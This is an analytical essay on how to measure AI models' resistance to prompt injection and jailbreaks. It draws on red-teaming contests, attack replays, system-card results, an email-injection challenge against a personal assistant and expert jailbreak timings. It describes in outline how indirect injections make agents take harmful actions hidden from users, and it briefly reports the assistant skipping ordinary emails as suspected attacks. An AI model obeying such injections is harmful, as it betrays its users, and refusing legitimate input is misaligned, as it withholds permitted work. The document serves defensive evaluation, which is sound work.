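OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calculates these rates by dividing successful attacks by all queries to the defender, so probing lowers the rate, as in Microsoft's challenge. If GPT-Red broke every scenario but always needed 25 queries to do so, its rate would be 4 per cent. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, but this figure is a share of scenarios and cannot be compared with the 3.77 per cent.

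Attacks that GPT-5.6 had not trained on give better evidence of its general robustness. Wallace and colleagues withheld from training the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89 per cent in the best case. These rates are much lower than the 96 per cent implied by the contest scenarios, though many of the held-out attacks were chosen because they had worked before.

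It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red, because OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. On one fixed set of known injections in connected apps, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9 per cent, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1 per cent and GPT-5.6 resisted 100 per cent. Most of that gain came with GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red's precursors were first used in training for GPT-5.2, but according to OpenAI's announcement they were first used for GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, the precursors did not contribute to most of the gain on that test.

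OpenAI has since released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports new tests of the model's resistance to jailbreaks by the company's latest internal attackers. Those tests would measure a change in the defence only if the same attackers also attacked GPT-5.6.

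## Gray Swan's public contests and the replay of their attacks on later models

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with an attacker it built itself. Gray Swan, an AI security company, instead invites the public to attack models from many developers at once. Developers release new models between contests, so each contest works as a round even though there are no defending teams.

Gray Swan held a large contest in attacking AI agents in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor. In March 2026 it published the results of another contest, limited to indirect prompt injection. In both, attackers tried to make an agent break a rule in a simulated setting, without knowing which company's model they faced. Each chat with an agent counts here as one attempt.

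### Why the two headline rates form no trend

The figures for the first contest come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and Gray Swan's (2025) counts for each model. The overall success rates are successes divided by chats.

| | Held March–April 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Kind of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
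| Success requires | A broken rule | A harmful action, hidden from the user |
| Chats | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Overall success rate | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.47% and 6.49% | 0.5% and 8.5% |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Length | One month | Three weeks |

The lowest rate fell by two-thirds, and the highest rose by almost a third. Neither comparison measures a change in the defences, because nearly everything else changed as well.

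No model is publicly known to have been in both contests. A shared model could have served as a frozen reference for comparing the two groups of attackers. Seven of the 22 models in the first contest are still anonymous, so there may have been an overlap, but outsiders can't use it.

The scenarios also differed between the contests. In the first, attackers could also talk to the agent directly, for example to get prohibited information out of it. The second covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer, with success rates of 4.82, 2.51 and 3.13 per cent respectively. With the same models and attackers, a different mix of these three settings could have produced an overall rate anywhere from 2.5 to 4.8 per cent.

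*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives a success rate of 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks in the first contest. Comparing this with the 3.2 per cent in the second would wrongly suggest an eightfold improvement. The paper's percentages must have a different denominator, because the same table gives 12.7 per cent for all attacks together, nearly four times the overall rate per chat.

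The concealment requirement also lowered the second contest's rates, by different amounts for different models. A program first checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then judged whether the agent's reply met further conditions, such as giving the user no hint of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of chats and met the other conditions in 53 per cent of those, which gives its rate of 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7 per cent of the harmful actions met the other conditions, so its rate of 0.5 per cent implies harmful actions in about 2 per cent of chats. If only harmful actions are counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5, rather than 17 times. Opus 4.5's rate is therefore low partly because some of its replies revealed the attack after it had carried out the harmful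 action.

A chat in the first contest could be a conversation of several turns, while a chat in the second consisted of one injection by the attacker and one response from the agent. The first contest also included several reasoning models, whereas in the second Gray Swan switched off the models' extended reasoning by default. For the second contest, it also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models.

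Prize money and the number of participants both fell by three-quarters, so the prize money per person stayed at about $86. The rules for winning prizes probably mattered more. Gray Swan's rules for the first contest counted only one success per person for each model and behaviour on the main leaderboards, and put a further $45,000 towards leaderboards based on quantity. Like Microsoft's scoring, the one-success limit pushes attackers towards targets they haven't beaten yet, which lowers the success rate. The quantity prizes presumably encouraged them to reuse attacks that worked, which raises it.

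Gray Swan promised to repeat the second contest every quarter, and it has held at least one more, in the first quarter of 2026, with 28 new scenarios. It does not appear to have published overall success rates for any repeat, but a set of attacks from that contest is public, and developers now use it to test new models. Gray Swan has also changed the incentives again. In its *Latest News*, it announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026, with its largest prize pool so far.

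### Who did the attacking

Comparing models within one contest is much safer than comparing models across contests, since the rules and the period are the same. The comparison still requires attackers to have put similar effort into each model. Gray Swan hid the models' names in both contests, so attackers could not avoid a model because of its reputation. In the second contest, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the more vulnerable models did not have noticeably more attackers. Gray Swan concludes that the success rates differ because of the models themselves, not because some received more attention.

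That is probably right for large differences, such as the one between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent. It is less convincing for small ones, because the number of attackers is a poor measure of their effort. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the chats and a similar share of the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 chats each, against about 80 for each of the other 414. A model's rate therefore depends mostly on what a few dozen people did, and two models with 150 attackers each may have received very different amounts of attention from that group.

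The number of chats also varied between models. Opus 4.5 received 12,000, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600, and the average was about 21,000. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 is too low if attackers gave up just before they would have learned how to beat it, and too high if they would have kept failing, because those extra failures would have lowered it. In the first contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the two hardest models to beat but received the most chats, 118,905, perhaps because the best attackers had run out of easier targets.

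Some contestants may have run out of targets. The top five finished the first contest with 924 distinct successes each, so Gray Swan had to rank them by speed. Since 924 is 44 times 21, each of them had very likely succeeded at all 44 behaviours on 21 models. People who kept trying could beat these models even though attacks succeeded in fewer than 7 per cent of chats with each one, and in fewer than 2 per cent with a few.

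Models that joined late are a further problem. OpenAI's o3 joined the first contest near the end and received 13,958 chats, while most models received more than 60,000. By then the attackers had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that worked on other models, which may have inflated o3's rate. GPT-5.1 joined the second contest when the second wave began, so its rate covers only that wave's scenarios, and all its attackers could already have practised.

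### Successes that grow in a straight line

For the second contest, Gray Swan plotted cumulative successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. The lines are nearly straight. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) interprets this to mean that more effort always produced more successes.

Participants had not used up the models' weaknesses by the end, because the lines would have flattened if they had been running out of attacks that worked. This matters most for the models with low rates, because it suggests that the few successful attacks on them did not all come from a handful of flaws found early.

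The line can stay straight even when attackers stop finding new weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 attempts in the first week bring ten successes from ten different ideas, and 1,000 attempts in the second week bring ten successes from one idea reused in ten scenarios. The line has the same slope in both weeks, although fixing a single weakness would have stopped all of the second week's successes. One participant did reuse an idea this way, writing a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For a few models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the line became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because attackers had found an effective attack and were using it widely.

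Attackers get better with practice, which should bend the line upwards, but they also use up the easier targets, which should flatten it. New scenarios in the second wave added more easy targets. The two trends can cancel out, so a constant rate could mean that attackers learned nothing or that they learned a lot while their targets got harder.

The overall success rate also doesn't give any one person's chance of success. A rate of 0.5 per cent over 12,000 attempts by many people doesn't mean that someone who makes 1,000 attempts on one scenario should expect five successes. They might get none or, once they have found something that works, several hundred.

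### Replaying 2,679 attacks

After the second contest, Gray Swan removed duplicates from the successful attacks and sampled up to nine for each pair of model and scenario. It ran the resulting 2,679 attacks against all 13 models in the contest and two others that had not taken part, but used only 2,449 of them on models that cannot process images. This replay compares whole models, whereas Microsoft's replay between the two phases of its email challenge compared versions of a single detector.

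Many of the attacks failed when Gray Swan reran them on the same model they had beaten. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, and the share was similar for some weaker models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had presumably not changed, but a language model's output is partly random, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. Gray Swan had tried each attack only once per model during the contest.

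Because chance affects which attacks succeed, keeping only the successful ones biases any later comparison. Suppose that 1,000 attacks each have a 5 per cent chance of working each time they are run. About 50 succeed, and the organisers keep those. If they run the 50 again on the same model, only about 5 per cent will succeed. The success rate of the kept attacks falls from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent, which looks like a large improvement even though the model has not changed.

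A developer who replays old attacks on a new model should therefore compare the result with a rerun on the old model, not with the original 100 per cent. If half of the attacks work again on the old model and a quarter work on the new one, the success rate has halved, whereas a comparison with the original 100 per cent would wrongly show a fall of three-quarters.

Gray Swan's replay allows this kind of comparison between two generations of Google's models. The attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison has its own selection effect, since 344 of the attacks were included only because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, so no attacks were included for beating it.

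The published figures limit how much this can matter. In the most extreme case, all 344 attacks would have worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro. The other 2,335 attacks would then have succeeded 37 per cent of the time on the older model and 18 per cent on the newer one, about half as often. The true difference is probably larger, since many of the 344 must have failed on the rerun.

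The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro resists that contest's attacks better than its predecessor did. As in any replay, though, the attacks were not written for the newer model.

The other new model was a version of China's Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. Of the attacks, 35 per cent succeeded against it, compared with 30 per cent against the reasoning version. The selection effect works in the opposite direction here, since 211 attacks were included in the set because they had succeeded against the reasoning version. The benefit of reasoning is therefore probably larger than five percentage points, at least for this model.

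Replays can also count successes that the attack did not cause. *CT0* (2026) reused attacks from the second contest on two models and, as a control, replaced the injected text with neutral text. In one scenario, the program that checks for the harmful action still reported a match for both models. Few replays include such a control, though it takes little effort and would show how many successes to subtract.

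### Attacks found on strong and weak models

Whether an attack works on other models depends heavily on which model it was found against. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models in the contest. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1 per cent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first contest showed a similar pattern. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists this one-way transfer among the main findings.

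Gray Swan suggests that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The transfer rates alone can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that attacks differ only in strength and models only in how much they can withstand. In that case, an attack that beats the strongest model would beat most of the others, while most attacks that beat a weak model would fail on a strong one.

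The mix of models that supplied the attacks largely determines what a replay can measure. Seven of the 13 models supplied 70 per cent of the 2,679 attacks, and Opus 4.5 supplied less than 2 per cent. When the set was replayed, about 67 attacks (2.5 per cent) succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks it had supplied worked again, so these made up at least a third of the successes. A new model about as strong as Opus 4.5 will also resist nearly all the attacks supplied by other models, so the few attacks that could distinguish it from other strong models will hardly affect its score.

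### Fixed attack sets in system cards

Developers now run Gray Swan's attack sets on their new models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. A fixed set serves as a baseline for comparing models if the setup and scoring also stay the same.

The first such set, Agent Red Teaming (ART), has 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest. In 2025, a single attack per behaviour beat most models on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, and with ten attacks per behaviour the rate was close to 100 per cent for most models. About a year later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that recent Claude models had nearly saturated the set. Anthropic had stopped using ART by the time Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026.

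Its replacement has 1,130 attacks from the contest of early 2026, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 puts an attacker's chance of success against that model at 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have such safeguards, so the setup probably does not favour Claude.

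The two columns do not fit together in the way one might expect. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table compares this with the reported figures. It also includes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark result for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

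| | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | If all attempts had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The reported figures are lower every time. Anthropic gives no reason, but the likely one is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, just as some of Luo and Han's requests to GPT-4o were. Write p̄ for the average chance over n scenarios and pᵢ for the chance in scenario i. Then

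$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

and the two sides are equal for k greater than 1 only if all the scenarios are equally easy.

An invented case comes close to GPT-5.6 Sol's figures. Suppose that attacks work 14.5 per cent of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22. The average is 3.1 per cent per attempt. Fifteen attempts would succeed 90 per cent of the time in the six weak scenarios, and so in 19 per cent of cases overall, close to the reported 20. The real chances are surely less tidy, but they must be quite uneven to produce such a large gap. (For Opus 5 the gap is small, and rounding makes its size uncertain. A rate of 0.15 per cent would also appear as 0.2, and would give 2.2 per cent within 15 attempts.)

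Anthropic's tests of computer use show this unevenness. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios. When Opus 5 used extended reasoning, 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded (about 15 of 2,800), all in one scenario. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, Shade would have broken about nine of the 14. The rate per attempt does not distinguish these two cases, although a defender would much rather repair one scenario than nine.

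Comparisons between models also depend on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when an attacker gets one attempt, but ten times as vulnerable when the attacker gets 15. Which ratio matters depends on how many times a real attacker could try before someone noticed.

### Ageing sets and training on the test

Attack sets become less useful as models improve. Once Claude models reached the limit of ART, it could no longer be used to tell whether the next model was better. The newer set may not last long either, since only 0.2 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 succeed. The problem is worse with older tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, gives results for 11 models on an adapted version of AgentDojo, an older benchmark in which every attack uses the same fixed message. Attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time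 against five of the models, and never against two. Reflection warns that a model with a score of zero may still fail against other attacks.

A set of attacks can become less effective over time because models have become more robust in general, or because developers have trained them on similar attacks. Either would lower the score. Dziemian writes that developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones so that they can train defences, while Gray Swan holds back the rest for future tests. Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful requests partly on data from Gray Swan. This is legitimate, because a developer who has thousands of working attacks ought to use them. But a model that does well on the held-back attacks may still resist only attacks like those used in training, because the two sets come from the same contest, and often from the same few people.

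On the newer Gray Swan set, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, almost no change. In OpenAI's test, however, GPT-Red did worse against each new release. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its gain in that test looks like resistance specific to those attacks. The two tests also differ in their scenarios and scoring, and either difference could explain some of the disagreement.

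Anthropic warns in the same system cards that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues' results with adaptive attackers. It therefore also tests its models against attackers who refine their attacks. One test has 129 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts in each. The table gives results for four Claude models with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards.

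| | Fixed set, success within 15 attempts | Browsing test, successful attempts | Browsing scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the four on the fixed set and the strongest in the browsing test. Mythos 5 is second best on the fixed set, but attackers broke more than half of the browsing scenarios. The fixed set covers coding, tool use and computer use but not this browsing product, so the reversal may have more to do with the setting than with how the attackers worked. Whatever the cause, a customer who chose a model for browsing by its score on the fixed set could have chosen badly. (With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, attackers broke one of the 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and none for the other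 three models.)

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the Opus 5 results real progress at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, but holds that nobody can prevent it in general. The fixed-set figures support the first claim but have no bearing on the second.

### Old and new models in the same contest

A better way to use a public contest is to enter the old and new models together. Anthropic did this before it released Sonnet 5. Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty with 11 new scenarios, hid the models' names, and let each participant score at most one success per scenario and model. Attackers succeeded in 1.41 per cent of chats with Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19 per cent of chats with Sonnet 5.

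In this round, the same attackers faced both the earlier and the later defence, with the same scenarios and rules, a comparison most competitions don't make. The attackers could also respond to what they saw, which isn't possible when old attacks are replayed. The scenarios were new, so Sonnet 5 can't simply have learned the answers. The fall of 87 per cent is therefore much closer to a measurement of defender adaptation than anything in the comparison of the 2025 and 2026 contests.

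Most of the fall came from coding, where the success rate dropped from 3.3 to 0.1 per cent. It dropped from 0.83 to 0.35 per cent in tool use and from 0.45 to 0.07 per cent in computer use. Each setting had only three or four scenarios, so a different choice could have changed the overall result considerably.

The attackers also probably knew Sonnet 4.6 better than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4.6 was in the early 2026 contest, and anyone who took part then could reuse attacks that had already worked on it. The attackers had one week with Sonnet 5 and did not know which of the anonymous models it was. Some of the difference between 1.41 and 0.19 per cent may therefore come from their having had more practice against Sonnet 4.6. Another bounty on the same two models a few months later would show how much.

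## What few or no successful attacks can show

In Gray Swan's bounty, attackers still beat Sonnet 5 in about one chat in 500. Other tests end with no successful attacks. For example, nobody got past all of Microsoft's stacked defences on GPT-4o-mini. How much such a result shows about a defence depends on who attacked, how long they tried and what they could learn from their failures.

### 6,000 emails to one assistant

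In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to attack his AI assistant, Fiu, by email. Fiu used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. Fiu had access to a file of secrets, and about 15 lines of prompt instructed it never to reveal them or carry out commands it found in emails.

According to the contest page (HackMyClaw, 2026), anyone could enter without registering, write in any language and try more than once, but only by email. Irarrázaval banned attacks on the server and threatened to block anyone who sent automated bulk messages. The first person to send him the secrets would win $100, which he and his sponsors raised to $1,000 within ten days. Fiu was technically able to send emails, but its prompt included an instruction to get its owner's approval first. Attackers whose emails failed got no reply.

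*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders and no leak after three days. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that by June there had been 6,000 attempts, still without a leak. That is about three emails per person. The teams that beat Microsoft's text classifier needed 89 emails on average, and they received feedback after each one.

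Commenters raised most of the objections within a day of the launch, in *HackMyClaw* (hentrep, 2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News. jimrandomh pointed out that Fiu read many emails at a time, so the clumsy attacks would make the subtle ones easier to spot. Others suspected that Fiu remembered earlier attacks and had become unusually wary. They were probably right, since Irarrázaval found a note in Fiu's memory, from around the 500th email, that the volume suggested a security exercise. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu also began to skip emails as likely injections, and he had to restart it several times. An assistant reading an ordinary inbox would have much less warning.

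Irarrázaval agreed that reading emails in batches affected the exercise, but said a new assistant for every email would cost too much. He defended the rule against unapproved replies as realistic, because most people would run OpenClaw that way. Commenters also complained that they learned nothing from a failed email, that $100 was too little to attract serious effort, and that Gmail's spam filter might have stopped many attacks before Fiu saw them. Another said they could not tell whether Fiu still did anything useful, which Amazon's utility tests would have shown. One participant in hentrep's thread reported a successful injection against the same software and model in a different setup.

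Irarrázaval concludes that clear instructions and a capable model stopped basic attacks. He adds that a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. Both statements fit the evidence.

### What 6,000 failures rule out

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is down to 5 per cent:

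$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 6,000 attempts it gives 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. If the true chance of success were any higher, all 6,000 attempts would fail less than 5 per cent of the time.

One in 2,000 sounds safe, but attackers can keep trying. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 further attempts is

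$$1-(1-0.0005)^{10{,}000} \approx 99\%$$

A much lower success rate would still be a problem. If one attempt in 10,000 worked, there would be a 55 per cent chance that all of 6,000 attempts failed, and a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the next 10,000 succeeded.

The calculation also treats each email as an independent test, which overstates how much evidence the emails provide. One person sent Fiu 20 variations in four minutes, and an idea that fails in one wording will often fail in the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the 6,000 emails contained 300 independent ideas, each tried in 20 versions. The upper limit on the success rate would then be 3/300, or 1 per cent per idea. An attacker with 100 new ideas would have up to a 63 per cent chance that at least one worked.

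Both limits apply only to more attempts of the same kind, by the same sort of people under the same conditions. If three of the 300 ideas came from experts, and all three failed, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 63 per cent on the chance that an expert's idea succeeds (the rule of three is too rough for such small numbers). If no experts took part, the contest gives no upper limit on their chance of success.

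### How much better a better attacker can be

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how much expertise adds to jailbreaking. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts put together another 500. Timm and colleagues call an attack a universal jailbreak if it works on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

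| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who tried only 100 random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had a 16 per cent chance of finding no universal jailbreak. In that case, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3 per cent on the success rate. That limit is correct for random attacks, but the experts' rate was 15 times as high. The random search still helped show where to look, because it did well in nearly the same areas as the experts.

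For the two models against which no attack succeeded, the rule of three gives upper limits on the success rate of 0.3 per cent for random attacks and 0.6 per cent for expert-guided ones. Neither limit applies to adaptive attackers, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out their methods. GPT-5.6 had already failed against adaptive experts. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI's system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, which may partly explain why no attack succeeded in Timm and colleagues' later test.

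Attackers usually do better when they can respond to a refusal, even without special expertise. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations, as reported in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). In conversations, the attack success rate rose from the low single digits to between 11 and 16 per cent against Anthropic's Claude models, and from about 18 to 73 per cent against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's three Nova models, however, resisted attacks better in conversations than with single prompts. So a finding of no successful attacks from one-shot emails is a poor guide to what persistent attackers could do.

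### Why successes become rarer

Most systems have had a few successful attacks, and their owners see the count fall. Suppose a company records 40 successful attacks in one year and 10 in the next. If attackers made 4,000 attempts in the first year and 1,000 in the second, the success rate was 1 per cent in both years, and the count fell only because there were fewer attempts. Alternatively, the number of attempts may have stayed at 4,000 while the few people behind most of the successes left for a better-paid target. The success rate would then drop from 1 to 0.25 per cent, although the system is as weak as before. The fall is evidence that weaknesses are harder to find only if equally skilled people worked equally hard in both years.

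Attackers can lose interest quickly. Fiu received two-thirds of its 6,000 emails in the first three days, even though the prize later rose tenfold. If a small, constant share of the emails had worked, the weekly number of leaks would have fallen sharply without any change to the assistant.

Attackers also have good reason to switch to models that are cheaper to break. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit costs about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for each of the two models that withstood its attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced these results, warns that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. The developer of the most expensive model to break may therefore see few successful attacks. The defence has a real benefit here, but the benefit depends partly on how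 weak the competing models are. If those models became as hard to break, some of the attackers would presumably return and try harder.

### Attackers who never got in

The $14,000 figure is a minimum, because FAR.AI stopped searching before it found anything. Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that something took longer, or cost more, than a certain amount. If an attacker gives up after eight hours, that observation is censored too, because it shows only that the attacker would have needed more than eight hours.

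Leaving out attackers who did not succeed makes a defence look weaker than it is, as with Microsoft's average of 89 submissions. In a hypothetical test, ten teams attack the same system for up to 40 hours. One succeeds at hour 5, two at hour 10 and one at hour 20. Another team quits at hour 8 and another at hour 15, and the last four are still trying when the test ends. The four successful teams took a median of 10 hours, but reporting that as the time needed to break the system would ignore the six teams that did not succeed.

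A survival curve uses all ten teams. At each success, the analyst takes the share of the teams still trying that did not succeed at that moment, and multiplies these shares together:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here nᵢ is the number of teams still trying just before time tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that succeed at that time.

| Hour | Teams still trying | Teams that succeed | Estimated share of teams not yet in |
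|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 90% × 6/8 = 67.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 67.5% × 4/5 = 54% |

An estimated 54 per cent of teams would still not have broken the system after 40 hours. The median time to break it is therefore more than 40 hours, at least four times the median for the successful teams alone. Counting the two teams that quit as if they had tried for the full 40 hours would be the opposite mistake. It would raise the estimate to 60 per cent and make the defence look slightly too strong.

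The method assumes that teams that quit would have done about as well as the others if they had stayed. Teams often quit because they are stuck, which makes the curve fall too fast and the defence look weaker than it is. If the best teams leave for a bigger prize, the defence looks stronger than it is.

For Fiu, every participant is a censored observation, so the curve stays at 100 per cent. But the average participant stopped after about three emails. Although the curve is based on thousands of emails, it provides very little evidence about whether someone who sends 50 would succeed.

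### Hours of expert work

Time to first success is a natural measure for defences that always fail eventually. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, so none of the times had to be censored. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts seeking help with biological misuse took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

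Taken on its own, the pair is unlikely to differ this much by luck. If the two systems were equally hard to break and the expert had the same chance of succeeding at every moment, the second attempt would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one case in 43. But AISI offers the pair as an example and says that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and kinds of misuse chosen. Someone who picks the most striking pair from many will find ratios this large much more often than that.

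The 10-minute attack involved finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack had to be invented. A developer could achieve most of the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours by blocking publicly known weaknesses. This would be worth doing because it stops attackers who can only copy, but it would not necessarily make the next new attack any harder to invent.

AISI's attackers have been changing too. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. If his team had improved by the time it tested the later system, the 40-fold figure understates how much more resistant that system was to attackers of the same skill.

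The 2026 figures cannot be added to this comparison. In May, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, described how Davies' team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, which Digital Today identifies as GPT-5.5, in about six hours. Although that is slightly less than seven hours, it could be a considerable improvement, because this attack sought help with hacking and AISI has often found other kinds of misuse much easier to unlock than biological misuse. In one contrast Davies gave, biological misuse took five hours to unlock and other harmful content took 10 minutes.

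Expert time also leaves out the work done by machines. The same New York Times report describes the team using its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. If the team writes a better algorithm, it may need fewer hours for the next model even if that model is harder to break. To measure a trend in the defences, AISI would have to record computing costs along with hours, and occasionally time how long its current experts and tools take to break an old model they had not studied.

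### The dispute over vulnerability reports

Security researchers argued over a similar question about ordinary software 20 years ago. If a program starts with a limited number of flaws and the company patches each one that people report, reports should become rarer as the program ages. Eric Rescorla looked for this decline in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), using ICAT, a US government database of known vulnerabilities. He grouped the vulnerabilities by program, for four operating systems, and also by the year the flawed software first appeared.

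Rescorla could not rule out from his data that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. He concluded that there was little evidence that finding and patching flaws made software much safer. Publishing a flaw also did definite harm, because attackers could use it against anyone who had not yet installed the patch. His argument relied partly on the idea that criminals would seldom find a flaw that researchers had left alone.

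Andy Ozment replied in 2005 that independent discovery was not so rare. Microsoft's security bulletins had credited more than one finder for just under 8 per cent of vulnerabilities. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and 15 versions. They traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it. This let them separate flaws in new code from flaws present at the start, which made up 62 per cent.

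Reports of these original flaws became rarer. The statistical evidence for the decline was strong, but the decline was slow. The median lifetime of an original flaw was at least 2.6 years. This is a lower bound because of censoring, since flaws that nobody has found yet can only lengthen the median.

The two results are compatible, because failing to rule out a constant rate does not show that the rate is constant. Ozment and Schechter also had much more precise information about when each flaw entered the code. OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their code for security, so other software may improve more slowly.

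Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. If more researchers were examining OpenBSD by the end of the period, the original code had improved by more than the reports suggest. If researchers had moved on from the old code to new features, some of the decline in reports came from less searching of the old code.

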